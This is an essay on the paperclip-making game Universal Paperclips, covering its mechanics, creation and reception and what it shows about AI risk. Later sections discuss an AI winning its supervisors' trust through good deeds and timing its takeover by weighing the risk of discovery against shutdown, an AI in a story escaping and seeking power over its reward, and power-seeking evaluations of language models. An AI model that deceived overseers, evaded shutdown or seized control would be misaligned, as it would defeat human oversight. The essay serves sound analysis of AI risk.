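A single probe with 4 points in Combat can never kill a lone Drifter, because 4 × 0.25 is exactly 1 and the result has to be greater than 1. With 5 points the chance is 33%, with 8 it is 83%, and with 10 the Drifter always dies. Putting only two or three points into Combat is therefore a waste unless the probes outnumber the Drifters where they meet. Two probes with 3 points each, for example, have a 56% chance of killing a single Drifter.

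The Combat trait doesn't protect the probe that has it, which survives an even collision 57% of the time at any Combat value. Probes are safer in greater numbers. One Drifter can't destroy either of two probes it meets together, while a probe that meets three Drifters survives only 19% of the time. The other protection is the OODA Loop, a project named after a military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. It lets probes use their Speed to dodge, raising the threshold in the second rule from 1 to 1 plus 0.4 for each point of Speed. With 2 points of Speed the threshold is 1.8, which 1.75*r* can't reach, so a single Drifter can no longer destroy a single probe.

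A further project names each battle and lets victories earn honor, the last of the game's currencies. Honor raises the maximum Trust that the probes may have. More Trust leads to more drift, which creates more Drifters to fight, and victories over them earn more honor. The player can also get 50,000 honor at once by building a Monument to the Driftwar Fallen out of 50 nonillion clips (5 × 10³¹), roughly 8,000 times as many as the whole Earth yielded. The honor gives the machine a practical reason to build a memorial, since a machine that cares only about paperclips otherwise has no obvious reason to mourn.

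### Ninety-two doublings

For most of the third stage, the displayed percentage of the universe the AI has explored barely seems to change. A Vice writer describes a friend whose screen showed "0.000000000000%" for a long time. Over the next few hours, the figure sped through the decimals to 1% and then 20%.

The game reaches the end of the universe through exponential growth. The AI enters space having used up the Earth, which is about 6 × 10²⁷ grams of matter. The game's universe holds enough matter for 30 septendecillion (3 × 10⁵⁵) clips, or about 3 × 10⁵⁵ grams at roughly a gram per clip. That is about 5 × 10²⁷ times the mass of the Earth. Since 2⁹² is also about 5 × 10²⁷, an AI that keeps doubling the matter it has found needs about 92 doublings to go from one planet to the whole universe.

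The display has twelve decimal places. Its last digit can't change until the AI has found a hundred-trillionth of the universe, about 50 trillion Earths' worth of matter. If each doubling takes five minutes, the wait divides up like this:

| Universe explored, as displayed | Doublings | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 45.5 | 3 hours 48 minutes |
| From the first digit to 1% | 39.9 | 3 hours 19 minutes |
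| From 1% to 100% | 6.6 | 33 minutes |

The growth rate is constant in this example, yet the player sees nothing happen for almost half the time and then explores half the universe in the last five minutes. Real games are less regular, because the player keeps redesigning the probes and the Drifters keep destroying them. Even so, the player with 77.6 octillion descendants had fewer than 14 of the 92 doublings left after exploring only 0.0066% of the universe.

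Lantz wrote the game in the programming language JavaScript, which has trouble with numbers this large. It stores each number in 64 bits, or binary digits. One bit records whether the number is positive or negative, 11 record its scale, and the other 52 hold its digits. 50 Years of Text Games explains that this is enough to store every whole number exactly up to a little over nine quadrillion. Beyond that, JavaScript keeps the number's approximate size but loses the final digits, as when a person writes "about 3.14 million".

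The count loses precision as early as the second stage. The screen there shows 97,665,230,705,956,900 clips, which is already past the limit for storing every whole number exactly. At that size, JavaScript can store only every sixteenth whole number. Near 3 × 10⁵⁵, the gap between stored numbers is about 5 × 10³⁹, so making one clip doesn't change the stored total. This doesn't matter during the expansion through space, when the factories make so many clips at a time, but it would make the counter appear stuck at the end, when clips come slowly again. Lantz dealt with this by adding code that overwrites individual characters of the displayed count.

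### Exile or dismantling

When no matter is left, a message from the Emperor of Drift appears among the projects, where the player has been buying upgrades for hours. It begins "Greetings, ClipMaker". The player has to click on each part to read the next, as if buying it, though the messages are free.

The Emperor says that everything the Drifters are was already in the AI, and that they speak "from deep inside yourself". It admits that they are quarrelsome and weak and have lost the war, but says that the AI now has no matter left to work on, and so no purpose. The Drifters offer the AI exile in a new world, where it can go on living "with meaning and purpose", if it leaves the remains of this one to them.

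A player who accepts the offer of another universe restarts the game with a small permanent advantage, which players of incremental games call "prestige". For 300,000 operations, the AI can escape to a neighbouring universe where demand for paperclips is 10% higher. For 300,000 creativity, it can enter a simulated universe where creativity grows 10% faster. The game shows a count of both kinds of move at the top of the page, and the mobile version also lets the player go back.

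A paperclip maximizer whose goal counts clips anywhere should accept the Drifters' offer of exile to a new universe, if it believes them. The new universe could supply another 30 septendecillion clips, and the old one can supply almost no more. If its goal counts only clips in this universe, or only real ones, exile is worthless and the AI should refuse.

Refusing permanently ends value drift and leaves the AI's own equipment as the only matter not yet made into paperclips. The player dismantles it in stages, starting with a little of the memory, then the probes, the drones, the factories, the tournaments, the quantum computer, the processors and the rest of the memory. Most steps use 100,000 operations, so the AI needs a hundred units of memory until nearly the end, which determines the order. Once the quantum computer is gone, the player can no longer restart the game, presumably because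 the restart project depends on it.

The AI built each part of its operation to make more clips. Now each part is worth only the wire it contains, and the drive for self-preservation that Omohundro predicted no longer applies, because surviving would no longer help the AI make clips. A writer in Vice, who interprets the game as a meditation on desire, felt "fear and grief" while watching the panels vanish one by one.

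At the end, the screen again shows a clip count and the "Make Paperclip" button, with 92 inches of wire left. No machines remain, so the player makes the last 92 clips by hand.

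## How was the game made, and how did it spread?

Lantz began Universal Paperclips as a way to learn JavaScript. He meant to spend a weekend on it, and it took him nine months.

Lantz was new to the language but had been designing games for more than twenty years. He had been director of game design at Gamelab, the studio behind the hit Diner Dash, and in 2005 he co-founded the studio Area/Code, where he made the phone puzzle Drop7. PCGamesInsider.biz's *Going where no clicker game has gone before* calls Drop7 his most successful release. Zynga, the maker of FarmVille, bought Area/Code in 2011, the year after Cow Clicker mocked Zynga's games. By 2017 Lantz was running New York University's Game Center and, according to 50 Years of Text Games, struggling to find time alongside teaching for a game of his own.

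### The genre came before the paperclips

In Y Combinator's podcast interview *Frank Lantz* (2018), Lantz recalls setting out to design a clicker game because he enjoyed them and thought he could probably make one. Clickers also appealed to him partly because of their bad reputation. He says people who wanted an example of a game that couldn't possibly be interesting used to name match-three puzzles, and now they name clickers. He thought of using paperclips only after he had started, and saw at once that they suited the game.

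Lantz's account, given fourteen months later, matches an email of his from the time of the release, quoted in GamesBeat's *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips*. The email is useful support because people tend to tidy such stories in hindsight. In it, Lantz first mentions his interest in incremental games and his love of Kittens Game. He wanted to make something with the same kind of complex, overlapping systems, "only smaller and more focused". He then mentions AI safety, a debate he had been following and thought would suit a clicker.

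PCGamesInsider.biz suggests instead that deeper themes guided the design throughout, but that is the interviewer's summary. Lantz himself said that the basic shape of the game was clear to him from the beginning, which fits the other accounts if "the beginning" means when he had his theme.

Lantz often read LessWrong, which had done much to popularize the paperclip maximizer. When the Y Combinator interviewer assumed that the game came from Bostrom's book, presumably *Superintelligence* (2014), Lantz credited Yudkowsky as well. *50 Years of Text Games* traces the theme to Bostrom's 2003 paper, but Lantz may well have come across the idea years later, through the book and the forum.

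### Growth curves, a battle display and a few storytellers

Two people helped Frank Lantz make the game, although GamesBeat calls it a solo project. One was his wife, Hilary Lantz, a software designer who often works with him. She worked out the equations for the growth curves.

Under those equations, the player goes from one paperclip to 30 septendecillion, which takes about 184 doublings. One player estimated that a full game takes six to eight hours, including some time away from the screen, so the count has to double every two to three minutes on average. The player races through without having to choose anything if costs rise too slowly, and gets stuck if they rise too fast.

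Some players got stuck. In *Play as an AI who makes paperclips*, the MetaFilter thread from the day after the release, one player was waiting half an hour for each new point of Trust. At a steady rate of production, each wait is about 1.62 times as long as the last, so the next two would have taken about 49 and 79 minutes. Another player who had had the same problem replied that adjusting the controls had doubled their income and let them buy more machines. If production doubled too, the 49-minute wait would fall to 24. Looking for improvements at this point works better than waiting, though the game has no on-screen explanation of this.

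Bennett Foddy, who made the display for the space battles, is best known for QWOP, a notoriously awkward running game in which the player controls the athlete's thighs and calves separately. The MetaFilter post warned his fans that Universal Paperclips is nothing like QWOP.

Lantz wrote the game in plain JavaScript, without the libraries most web developers relied on by 2017. Anyone can therefore read and change its code in a browser, and players began doing so within hours. One who had bought too many processors typed two lines into the browser's console to replace ten of them with ten units of memory. Another wrote a loop that pressed the "Make Paperclip" button 957 times.

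Lantz told GamesBeat that he worked on the plot by asking himself what a great storyteller would do. He named Erik Wolpaw, a writer on the Portal games, in which an AI torments the player; Ted Chiang, who writes science fiction; and Jorge Luis Borges. He meant each step in the story to follow logically from the ones before, and didn't think of the big turns as twists. The HypnoDrones, for example, follow more or less logically from the marketing budget.

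PCGamesInsider.biz's interviewer also brought up Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937), which follows a man from a hillside out across the universe and back. Lantz replied that this was "exactly the effect I'm going for". Because the interviewer mentioned the book first, his answer doesn't prove that he had it in mind while making the game. The game does follow the same pattern, ending with the button it began with.

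The only music is "Riversong", a 1971 track by the electronic duo Tonto's Expanding Head Band, which plays late in the game.

Lantz released the game for free because he wanted as many people as possible to play it. Unlike the Facebook games, it doesn't sell upgrades or ask players to recruit their friends. He hoped it would be "playable philosophy", giving people first-hand experience of pursuing an arbitrary goal.

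### The first days

Lantz announced the game on Twitter on 9 October 2017. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* quotes his description of it, "you play an AI who makes paperclips".

The MetaFilter thread opened at 12:20 the next morning. At 6:24 a player wrote that they had finished the game the day before and still couldn't decide whether it was "a horrendous waste of time" or the most satisfying game they had ever played. Other commenters were at different stages of the game, with some asking about the best price for a clip and others discussing drones and quantum chips. One newcomer joked that an AI must be writing the comments.

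Reviews followed almost immediately. Rock Paper Shotgun, GamesBeat and Vice's technology site Motherboard covered the game on 10 October, and The Verge and the A.V. Club on the 11th. A post on the blog Kottke.org described it as "making the rounds". The Vice essay compared the game's spread to a virus and found it natural for a funny and very addictive game.

The game probably also spread because it was easy to share and to play at work. Players needed only a link, with nothing to install or pay for, and GamesBeat's reviewer thought parts of the screen resembled an Excel sheet. One player ran it in the office for two days before the company's security software blocked the site. Another, who kept it on a second monitor while working, saw their eleven-year-old son glance at the soaring figures and was sure he now thought his parent was "a very successful businessperson".

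### How many people played it

Three player counts have been published, and none has been independently audited. Wired reported the earliest, about 450,000 players in the first 11 days. Eurogamer repeated it in an April 2018 article, along with Wired's claim that most of those players had finished the game. hotgameznews' *On mouse clicks and paperclips* (2018), a repost of that article's opening, also gives the second count, about 1.2 million, and attributes it to the game's developer. *50 Years of Text Games* gives the third, two million, without a source. Its wording suggests that the game had reached this total by Lantz's podcast interview in December 2018, though the number could be from later.

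If the first two counts are right, the game gained about 41,000 players a day at first and about 4,400 a day over the next five and a half months. The initial rush had faded, but thousands of new players a day is still very good for a free browser game after half a year.

The counts probably differ from the number of people who played. The game has no accounts and saves progress in the browser, so someone who started at the office and again at home could easily be counted twice, and two people sharing a computer could be counted once. The claim that most players finished is harder to believe. Finishing takes most of a working day, and even among the enthusiasts on MetaFilter, one player gave up at the stock market and another quit after learning that there was a universe to explore after the Earth. The claim would be more plausible if the 450,000 excluded everyone who closed the page within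 a few minutes, but Eurogamer repeats the figure without defining a player.

Even if the true total were half of what 50 Years of Text Games reports, a million people would still have played a text-only game about a philosophical thought experiment.

### What players and reviewers made of it

Much of the praise was for the way the game keeps changing. One MetaFilter member who generally liked idle games complained that they usually settle into a single best strategy. In Universal Paperclips, the best price, purchase and use of the player's attention keep shifting, so players have something to think about while the numbers climb. Kittens Game, which Lantz took as his model, also keeps changing, but it takes far longer and has no real end. In *The unclicked life is not worth living* (Wordshore, 2019), a later MetaFilter thread, several players were grateful that Universal Paperclips finishes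 within a day or so. One quoted a Kittens Game player who was quitting after three or four years.

Reviewers also enjoyed the tone. Rock Paper Shotgun called the game "a darkly comic tale" inside an openly manipulative clicker. GamesBeat's reviewer liked the sudden bursts of music and the koans, short riddling sayings that appear among the status messages. The story affected some players before they fully understood it. One reported "genuine chills" on realizing what the Drifters were.

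The game won over some writers who disliked clickers or games with dull subjects. How-To Geek's *A Clicker Game About Paperclips Changed How I Think About Gaming* is by a writer who used to sneer at clickers and then return to Skyrim, a lavish fantasy game, for another fifty hours. GamesBeat's *This paper clip sim will cause your next existential crisis* compares the game to FinGame, a business simulator made up of a spreadsheet and sliders, which the writer remembers as "a snoozer". Both games involve running a business in an unpredictable market, but the writer found Universal Paperclips gripping. Emanuel Maiberg of Motherboard was a little embarrassed by how much he liked the game, and couldn't work out what Lantz was trying to say with it.

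The harshest criticism of Universal Paperclips as a game is in Pacific Standard's *Clicker Games, Capitalism, and the End of Work*, which calls it "only mechanistically compelling". According to the article, the game has neither a story that feeds a pleasant fantasy nor the sophisticated problem-solving that makes other games, and good work, enjoyable. New panels such as quantum computing serve mainly to keep the player clicking.

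The point about fantasy is fair, since few people dream of making paperclips, though the story moved many players. The point about problem-solving is weaker, because balancing factories against drones or designing a probe that survives takes thought, and players argued over both at length. The criticism fits the quantum computer best. In 2019, a player who had reached it had "no idea what it does", and the solution is to watch some squares and click when they go dark.

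Players also had more practical complaints. Several wanted to exchange processors for memory but found no way to do it. Lantz may have added the project that allows this later, or these players may not have reached it. One player's price display showed "NaN", JavaScript's code for "not a number", and clip production stopped. Another found that the game ran much better in Chrome than in Firefox. Rhizome, an organization for digital art, mentioned screenburn and sore joints after a few hours. A player who had gone back to Cookie Clicker could "only watch monochrome numbers spin up for so long".

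By 2019, at least one player had read so much about the game's secret depths that they found the plot disappointing. This player preferred the storytelling in A Dark Room, another incremental game from 2013.

### The mobile version, the lists and the New Yorker

The game's popularity prompted Lantz to make a paid version for phones, which was out by late November 2017, about six weeks after the original. The iPhone version came before the Android one. The tagline was "You won't be able to stop." In 2019 a player who had finished the free game was happy to have paid $1.99 to play the whole thing again on a phone.

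In December 2017 The Verge named Universal Paperclips one of its 15 best games of the year, and Polygon ranked it 37th of 50. It was nominated for a Webby Award in the strategy and simulation category in 2018. In November 2019 Polygon ranked it 67th among the 100 best games of the decade. Polygon's opinion of the game had almost certainly risen since 2017, because if the 36 games ranked above it that year had all stayed ahead, games from a single year would have filled more than half of the 66 places above it.

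The New Yorker published Neima Jahromi's essay on the game on 28 March 2019. Wordshore, who had played the game on its first morning, posted the essay to MetaFilter the same day. The post quotes Lantz explaining that, as a contrarian, he was attracted to clickers because they are "considered gutter culture" and have an addictive quality "like slot machines". The essay seems to have brought the game at least a few new players. One commenter started playing because of the post and did not look up for 45 minutes. The first academic article on the game, by Schmalzer, also appeared in 2019.

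Lantz told the New Yorker that he had been lucky with the timing, because there was just enough public discussion of AI safety. "The meme weather was good for me", he said. This is plausible, but the effect of timing is hard to separate from the other causes. Candy Box! and Cookie Clicker had gone viral in 2013 without a topical theme, so a good clicker doesn't need one. The theme probably mattered more for who wrote about the game, since a magazine like the New Yorker is unlikely to publish an essay about a clicker unless there is something else to discuss.

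### The game and its maker since

*Universal Paperclips* was still online in the autumn of 2026, free to play in a browser, with links to both mobile versions and to a T-shirt shop. The game's front page still listed the Android version as "coming soon", although the page behind it linked to that version.

On 4 September 2026 Killscreen, a publication about games and culture, recommended the game again. Warren (2026), in *Universal Paperclips Turns AI Doom Into a Meditation*, describes six hours of "quiet acquisition" and suggests that the game, an AI joke in 2017, plays differently now. Few players in 2017 had used an AI system that could hold a conversation or write a program, but a great many had by 2026. By then, AI systems escaping their makers' control had also become a subject of news reports as well as thought experiments.

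In 2017, Rock Paper Shotgun asked Lantz why AIs are so frightening, and he answered that "they are like us but not us". He said they blur the line between objects and beings and remind us that we too may be collections of matter obeying cause and effect. He also joked that they sneak into our rooms at night and steal our prescription medicine. His answer leaves out the danger that his own game depicts.

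Lantz later took up the subject in his newsletter, *Donkeyspace*, which covers "games, philosophy, and art in the age of AI". In March 2023 the writer David Chapman recommended it for conveying how incredible the new AI systems felt. This suggests that Lantz was fascinated by them, but gives little indication of whether he had become more or less worried.

Lantz has also kept making games, several of them about words. They include Babble Royale in 2021 and Towers of Babble, which combines Scrabble with strategy. In November 2026, the games site Kotaku covered Towers of Babble in *Universal Paperclips Creator Blends Scrabble And Strategy In Towers Of Babble* (Kotzer, 2026). The headline identified Lantz by Universal Paperclips, which he had once planned to finish in a weekend.

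## What does the game show about AI risk, and what does it leave out?

Bostrom names five things that agents with almost any goal would seek as a means to it: resources, better technology, greater intelligence, survival and the preservation of the goal itself. The player of Universal Paperclips spends nearly the whole game on resources, technology and computing power. Survival and preserving the goal matter only once the Drifters appear, because nothing threatens either before then.

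### Money, computing power and trust

Money is the game's clearest example of something wanted only as a means. In the first stage the player thinks about it constantly, but it helps the paperclip count only by paying for wire, machines, advertising and goodwill. When the AI takes over the planet, money disappears from the screen, and the player has no reason to miss it because the AI can now take matter directly.

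Computing power works the same way. The player works hard to get 70 units of memory because the HypnoDrones need them, then scraps all of it at the end for wire. By then the player has behaved much as Omohundro predicts a machine would, usually without having read his work.

Trust follows from the same reasoning, though it isn't on Bostrom's list. People control the AI's hardware, so anything that makes them more willing to hand it over helps the AI make paperclips. Describing the relationship from the AI's side, Lantz told Y Combinator that the human managers keep granting it more power as it proves itself, until it no longer needs them and can "brush them aside".

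The AI does good deeds to win its supervisors' trust, so those deeds are poor evidence of good intentions. In the game, the supervisors give it 10 more points of Trust for curing cancer. Suppose that beforehand they thought there was a 10% chance that it cared only about paperclips. An AI devoted to human welfare would cure cancer, but so would a paperclip maximizer that needed their trust. If both are equally likely to do it, the supervisors' estimate should stay at 10%.

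The humans in the game might learn more about whether the AI cares about people from the order of its good deeds. An AI that did care would probably cure cancer before baldness, but nobody in the game seems to be checking the order.

### Why the HypnoDrones wait

In comments Wired published in October 2017, Yudkowsky judged the game's basic picture of superintelligence probably correct. "The AI is building hypnodrones, but not releasing them before it's ready," he said. He added that the game has no long war with humanity because the AI is too smart for that.

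Whether waiting is the smart choice depends on the risk of discovery. Let *p* be the AI's chance of success if it attacks now, *q* its higher chance if it waits until it is ready, and *d* the chance that people discover its plans in the meantime and shut it down. Waiting is better when

(1 − *d*) × *q* > *p*

Suppose an AI's immediate attack would succeed 60% of the time and a well-prepared one 99% of the time. If the risk of discovery while it prepares is 20%, waiting succeeds about 79% of the time, so the AI should wait. If the risk is 50%, waiting succeeds slightly less than half the time, so it should attack immediately. In Universal Paperclips nobody investigates the AI, so the risk is zero and waiting only delays its attack.

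The player doesn't weigh any of this. The release seems to require 100 Trust, so an impatient player can't attack early and lose. Yudkowsky's praise fits the AI as a character in Lantz's story, but players are patient only because the game makes them wait.

### Does the player experience the orthogonality thesis?

Lantz has argued that the game conveys a version of the orthogonality thesis, because an absorbed player applies real intelligence to a worthless goal. In his email to GamesBeat, he wrote that players learn what it is like to be "a disembodied intelligence that is ruthlessly pursuing an arbitrary goal". He also thought that a good clicker game puts people in touch with the "raw, goal-seeking id" in their own minds.

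Players of Universal Paperclips see at once that paperclips are worthless, but they still spend hours working out the right ratio of drones to factories. This answers a common objection to the orthogonality thesis, that a clever machine would notice the paperclips are worthless and stop, because it shows that seeing a goal as worthless need not interfere with planning for it.

Players of Universal Paperclips raise the paperclip count because they enjoy the game, and when they stop enjoying it they close the page, as some people on MetaFilter did. A paperclip maximizer's goal is the paperclips themselves, so even if it could feel bored, boredom would give it no reason to stop.

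Players also choose to take on the goal. Lantz told Y Combinator that he wants their absorption to be "consensual", and said that he starts a new game hoping it will hook him: "I don't currently want it, but I want to want it." Bostrom's argument about goals implies that a paperclip maximizer would almost always refuse a new desire. Players can safely accept one because they keep all their other goals and expect to drop this one by the end of the day.

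Lantz hopes that players will fall into the game, then lean back and wonder what else in their lives is like it, though he conceded that he might be describing "something that's not really happening". A maximizer can't step back in this way because it has no other goals by which to judge the one it has. The game can therefore give players a feel for planning toward a goal they don't value, but this is less than Lantz claims for it, because players keep their own values while they play.

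### A list of useful projects

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, an agent would work out for itself that money, computing power and control are useful. The player doesn't have to, because Lantz turned those conclusions into a list of projects, each with a short description and the resources it requires. A player can reach the HypnoDrones by choosing whichever project comes up next.

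Lantz wrote the list of projects that players choose from, which limits what the game can show about AI risk. With the same currencies and growth curves, he could have written a list on which the AI asks permission before every expansion, and players would have bought those projects just as eagerly. Their behaviour shows that people buy upgrades, but it isn't evidence that a real AI would think of HypnoDrones.

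On a smaller scale, players do find means for themselves. Nobody tells them to take the harvesters apart to pay for factories, or to buy the supervisors a gift instead of waiting for the next Trust milestone. A player who works this out has discovered that the quickest way to make more paperclips is to first do something unrelated to paperclips. This is the reasoning behind the convergence thesis, although the player chooses from options that were narrowed down in advance.

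Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that an intelligent mind without complex values couldn't narrow down its options. On his account, a mind needs values to judge what is relevant. Animals evolved such values, so a thirsty animal looks for water and ignores almost everything else. Without them, a mind faces what AI researchers call the frame problem, in which possible actions and their side effects multiply so fast that no physical computer could evaluate them all. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis fails for real-world intelligence, and instrumental convergence with it. He thinks language models avoid the frame problem because they learn from human writing what matters to people, and absorb human values in the process.

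In Heylighen's terms, Lantz's list solves the frame problem for the player, who chooses among a few projects instead of everything a superintelligence could do. But Heylighen's argument works best against a machine that calculates the single best action. Bostrom's scenario only needs a machine that is much better than people at finding good actions, and rough shortcuts can be enough for that. Chess programs beat every human player without examining every possible game. A machine could also know what people find relevant without sharing their values. The player's human values help them play the game well, but they still destroy the world in it.

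### No off switch and no rivals

Nobody in Universal Paperclips tries to turn the AI off. Its supervisors' only recorded actions are to grant Trust and accept money. The AI therefore doesn't have to guard its power cord, as Omohundro's chess robot has reason to do, or hide its plans, copy itself to another machine or talk anyone out of shutting it down. The last three are among the behaviours that worry researchers most.

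The filmmaker Alberto Roldán wanted to fill this gap. By 2019 he had nearly finished drafting a script for a film of the game, with many more people in it. He describes the script in a New Yorker passage that a commenter quoted under Jayson_Virissimo's post. He thought the AI's keepers would be hugely rich technology bosses who told themselves they were healing the world and had little interest in questioning the machine that was making them richer. This would explain why nobody stops the AI, something the game leaves to the player's imagination.

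The game's AI has no equals. It drives its business competitors out of the market, and the Drifters offer it a deal only after they have lost the war. Bostrom had suggested that the first superintelligence might have no rival. Lantz builds this assumption into the game without comment, but it matters because if several AIs of similar power wanted different things, each would have a reason to keep the others from taking everything.

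*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) treats many stories of single-minded AIs as versions of the tragedy of the commons. A fishing fleet empties the sea because nobody charges it for the fish that others lose. Similarly, a paperclip AI uses up the Earth because it doesn't pay for what it takes from everyone else. The paper's remedy is to make agents pay, and one of the methods it builds on is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. Each agent reports how much it values each outcome. The mechanism then picks the outcome with the highest total value and charges each agent for the loss that its participation causes the others.

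Suppose turning a field into a paperclip factory is worth 50 to a paperclip AI, and keeping the field is worth 80 to the farmers who use it. Under the mechanism, the farmers keep the field. If the factory were worth 100 to the AI, the AI would get the field and pay 80, the amount the farmers lose. The AI also has no reason to lie. If it claimed the factory was worth 100 when it was worth 50, it would pay 80 for something worth 50.

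An AI can be relied on to pay for what it uses only as long as somebody can make it pay. The AI in Universal Paperclips pays for its wire during the first stage, when it needs people's cooperation, and stops paying once it has released the HypnoDrones. Rivals strong enough to enforce payment might still restrain an AI. That is a serious objection to the game's picture of one AI against a helpless world, but it isn't much comfort if one AI gets far enough ahead of the others.

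### A goal requested or a goal produced by training

The player's AI has its goal from the first click, and the game never explains where the goal came from. People tell the paperclip story in two ways. Either the makers ask for the wrong thing and get it, or they ask for something sensible but training produces a machine with a different goal.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives examples of simple AI systems going wrong in both ways. Researchers rewarded one agent for seeing few tomatoes that needed watering, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Its designers had rewarded the wrong thing, a mistake known as reward mis-specification.

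Another agent learned to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Nothing was wrong with the request, so a more careful instruction would not have helped, although it would have with the tomatoes. While the agent was learning, pursuing keys and pursuing open chests presumably led to much the same behaviour, so training could not favour one goal over the other. Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization.

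*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers should expect both kinds of failure. It says that nobody can turn what people want into an exact formal objective, and that even if somebody could, a trained model would depart from it, because models can only approximate an objective, learn from limited data and never finish optimizing. Without a mathematical description of these gaps, developers can't tell which are harmless and which lead to disaster when a powerful system optimizes hard.

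This distinction probably explains why LessWrong renamed the paperclip maximizer the "squiggle maximizer". Paperclips are useful, and a company might well ask a machine to make them, so the old name suggests that the AI's makers got what they asked for. The new name stresses that the goal is worthless and unintended, since nobody would ask for squiggles. An example of Yudkowsky's, which Heylighen retells, falls somewhere in between. People ask a machine for human happiness, but it measures happiness by counting smiles and fills the universe with tiny smiley faces.

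In Universal Paperclips, the AI's makers get what they asked for. The AI starts in a business that sells paperclips, and people trust it more as it makes more of them. Its makers evidently wanted paperclips, and their mistake was to leave out everything else they cared about. Taken alone, the game suggests that better instructions would have prevented the disaster, but they would not have helped with an AI like the key collector, which pursued something other than what its makers asked for.

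### A story that includes the training

Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) describes how an AI might get such a goal without anyone choosing it. A researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts a routine training run to satisfy a reviewer. The program, HQU, trains on a vast range of games, texts and web tasks. Taking control of the environment works on one task after another, so HQU learns to use it as a general way to solve problems.

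During the night, HQU forms a concept of itself. It then comes across an old web page about Clippy, an evil AI that makes paperclips, and notices that Clippy's history looks like its own. HQU assigns a probability of about 0.001% to being Clippy. Later its training text includes a review of a "universe-wide game about paperclips", and HQU imagines the ending, in which Clippy seizes the computers that control its reward and sets the reward higher. The reward HQU imagines is astronomical, and at odds of one in 100,000, anything more than 100,000 times the normal reward would make acting like Clippy look worthwhile, ignoring any penalty for being wrong.

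In Branwen's story, a game very like Lantz's helps to create the dangerous AI, HQU. HQU seeks reward rather than paperclips, and it knows that its makers would call its plan cheating. Omohundro's chess robot could similarly raise its count of wins without playing chess. HQU plans to take over the world because somebody might otherwise switch off the computer that holds the reward.

Branwen's AI also risks being discovered, which Lantz's never does. After escaping to another computer, it can't tell whether anybody has noticed. It decides to move fast instead of hiding for years, and the narrator calls this the biggest mistake it will ever make. In terms of the inequality above, it overestimated *d*.

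The story is no more evidence than the game is, since Branwen could choose whatever happened next. But he had to give each step a cause that a machine-learning researcher might recognize, and he states in the subtitle that the story draws on real research into training. Unlike Universal Paperclips, the story therefore gives readers particular steps to dispute, such as whether a model would ever come to identify with a character it had read about.

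### Does value drift fill the gap?

Value drift is the only process in the game that changes a goal. It resembles the squiggle maximizer more closely than anything in the first two stages does, because nobody intended to create the Drifters it produces.

But although more Trust leads to more Drifters, the game never explains what in a probe's construction or experience turned it against paperclips. It offers nothing like the shortage of keys that could explain the key collector's behavior. Drift also happens too late to explain the AI's own goal, which was fixed long before it built any probes.

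Drift also seems to conflict with the theory. Bostrom expects an agent to protect its goal even more carefully than its survival, yet this superintelligence keeps making copies that it knows may turn against it. The theory does allow for this if the loyal copies make more paperclips than are lost to the disloyal ones, which can happen when the player puts the extra Trust into copying. The AI accepts some misalignment because production is growing, as its supervisors did in the first stage.

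### Useful means and pursued means

Thorstad's main objection to instrumental convergence is that its defenders shift between claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger one is that agents would pursue power. The argument for catastrophe requires a still stronger claim, that they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad observes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

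Universal Paperclips avoids this objection by giving the AI only one goal, so the AI would almost automatically pursue whatever is useful for achieving it. Thorstad asks whether anybody will build such an AI, and he thinks language models make it less likely. He told GPT-4o, a model he describes as far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research, as a machine does in an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

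This shows that the model understands what people want, but a paperclip maximizer might understand that too. The AI in the game can complete the Coherent Extrapolated Volition project and keep making paperclips. Better evidence would come from what models do when a forbidden shortcut would help them.

### Tests on language models

The tests closest to the paperclip maximizer check whether a language model stops when it should. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, starts from the thought experiment and examines whether runaway optimization still matters for language models. Earlier discussions of the problem were mostly about agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) presents the same research as a paper.

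Much like the player of Universal Paperclips, the models receive a few numbers in plain text and choose an action at each step. In some tasks they have to keep one or more quantities near a target, as a body does with its temperature, and both too much and too little lower the reward. Another task has several goals with diminishing returns, so balancing them earns more reward. The models did well for a while and then fell into systematic errors that resembled runaway maximizing. The errors began long before the models reached the limit on how much text they could take in at once, so that limit doesn't explain them.

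The reward in these tasks already penalized excess, and the models could see their rewards as they worked, so their errors can't be due to being told to produce as much as possible. The result is therefore more relevant to goals that training produces than to the game's version of the story. But losing track of a target in a toy task is very different from planning to take over the world.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) examines whether training on a reward makes a model more inclined to seek power. The study tested 16 versions of one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive points in its training. It used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks on topics such as evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying and deception, from *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025). A second AI model judged whether each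 answer contained the kind of reasoning that the convergence thesis predicts.

The model did this in 19 of 76 tasks (25.0%) after learning from example answers, and in 29 (38.2%) after training on which answers people prefer. The last phase rewarded it for answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding. The count rose to 35 (46.1%) early in that phase but fell to 9 (11.8%) by the end.

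The figure ended below where it started, and a larger model in the same family also finished lower, at 22.4% compared with 35.5%. If optimizing for reward steadily strengthened the drive for power, the figure should have kept rising. The peak is the least certain part of the result. When Alparslan and colleagues had another AI judge the same answers, the two judges agreed on only 55% of them at the peak, barely more than guessing would produce, and on 88% at the end. The test also measures what a model writes about such situations, which may differ from what it would do in them.

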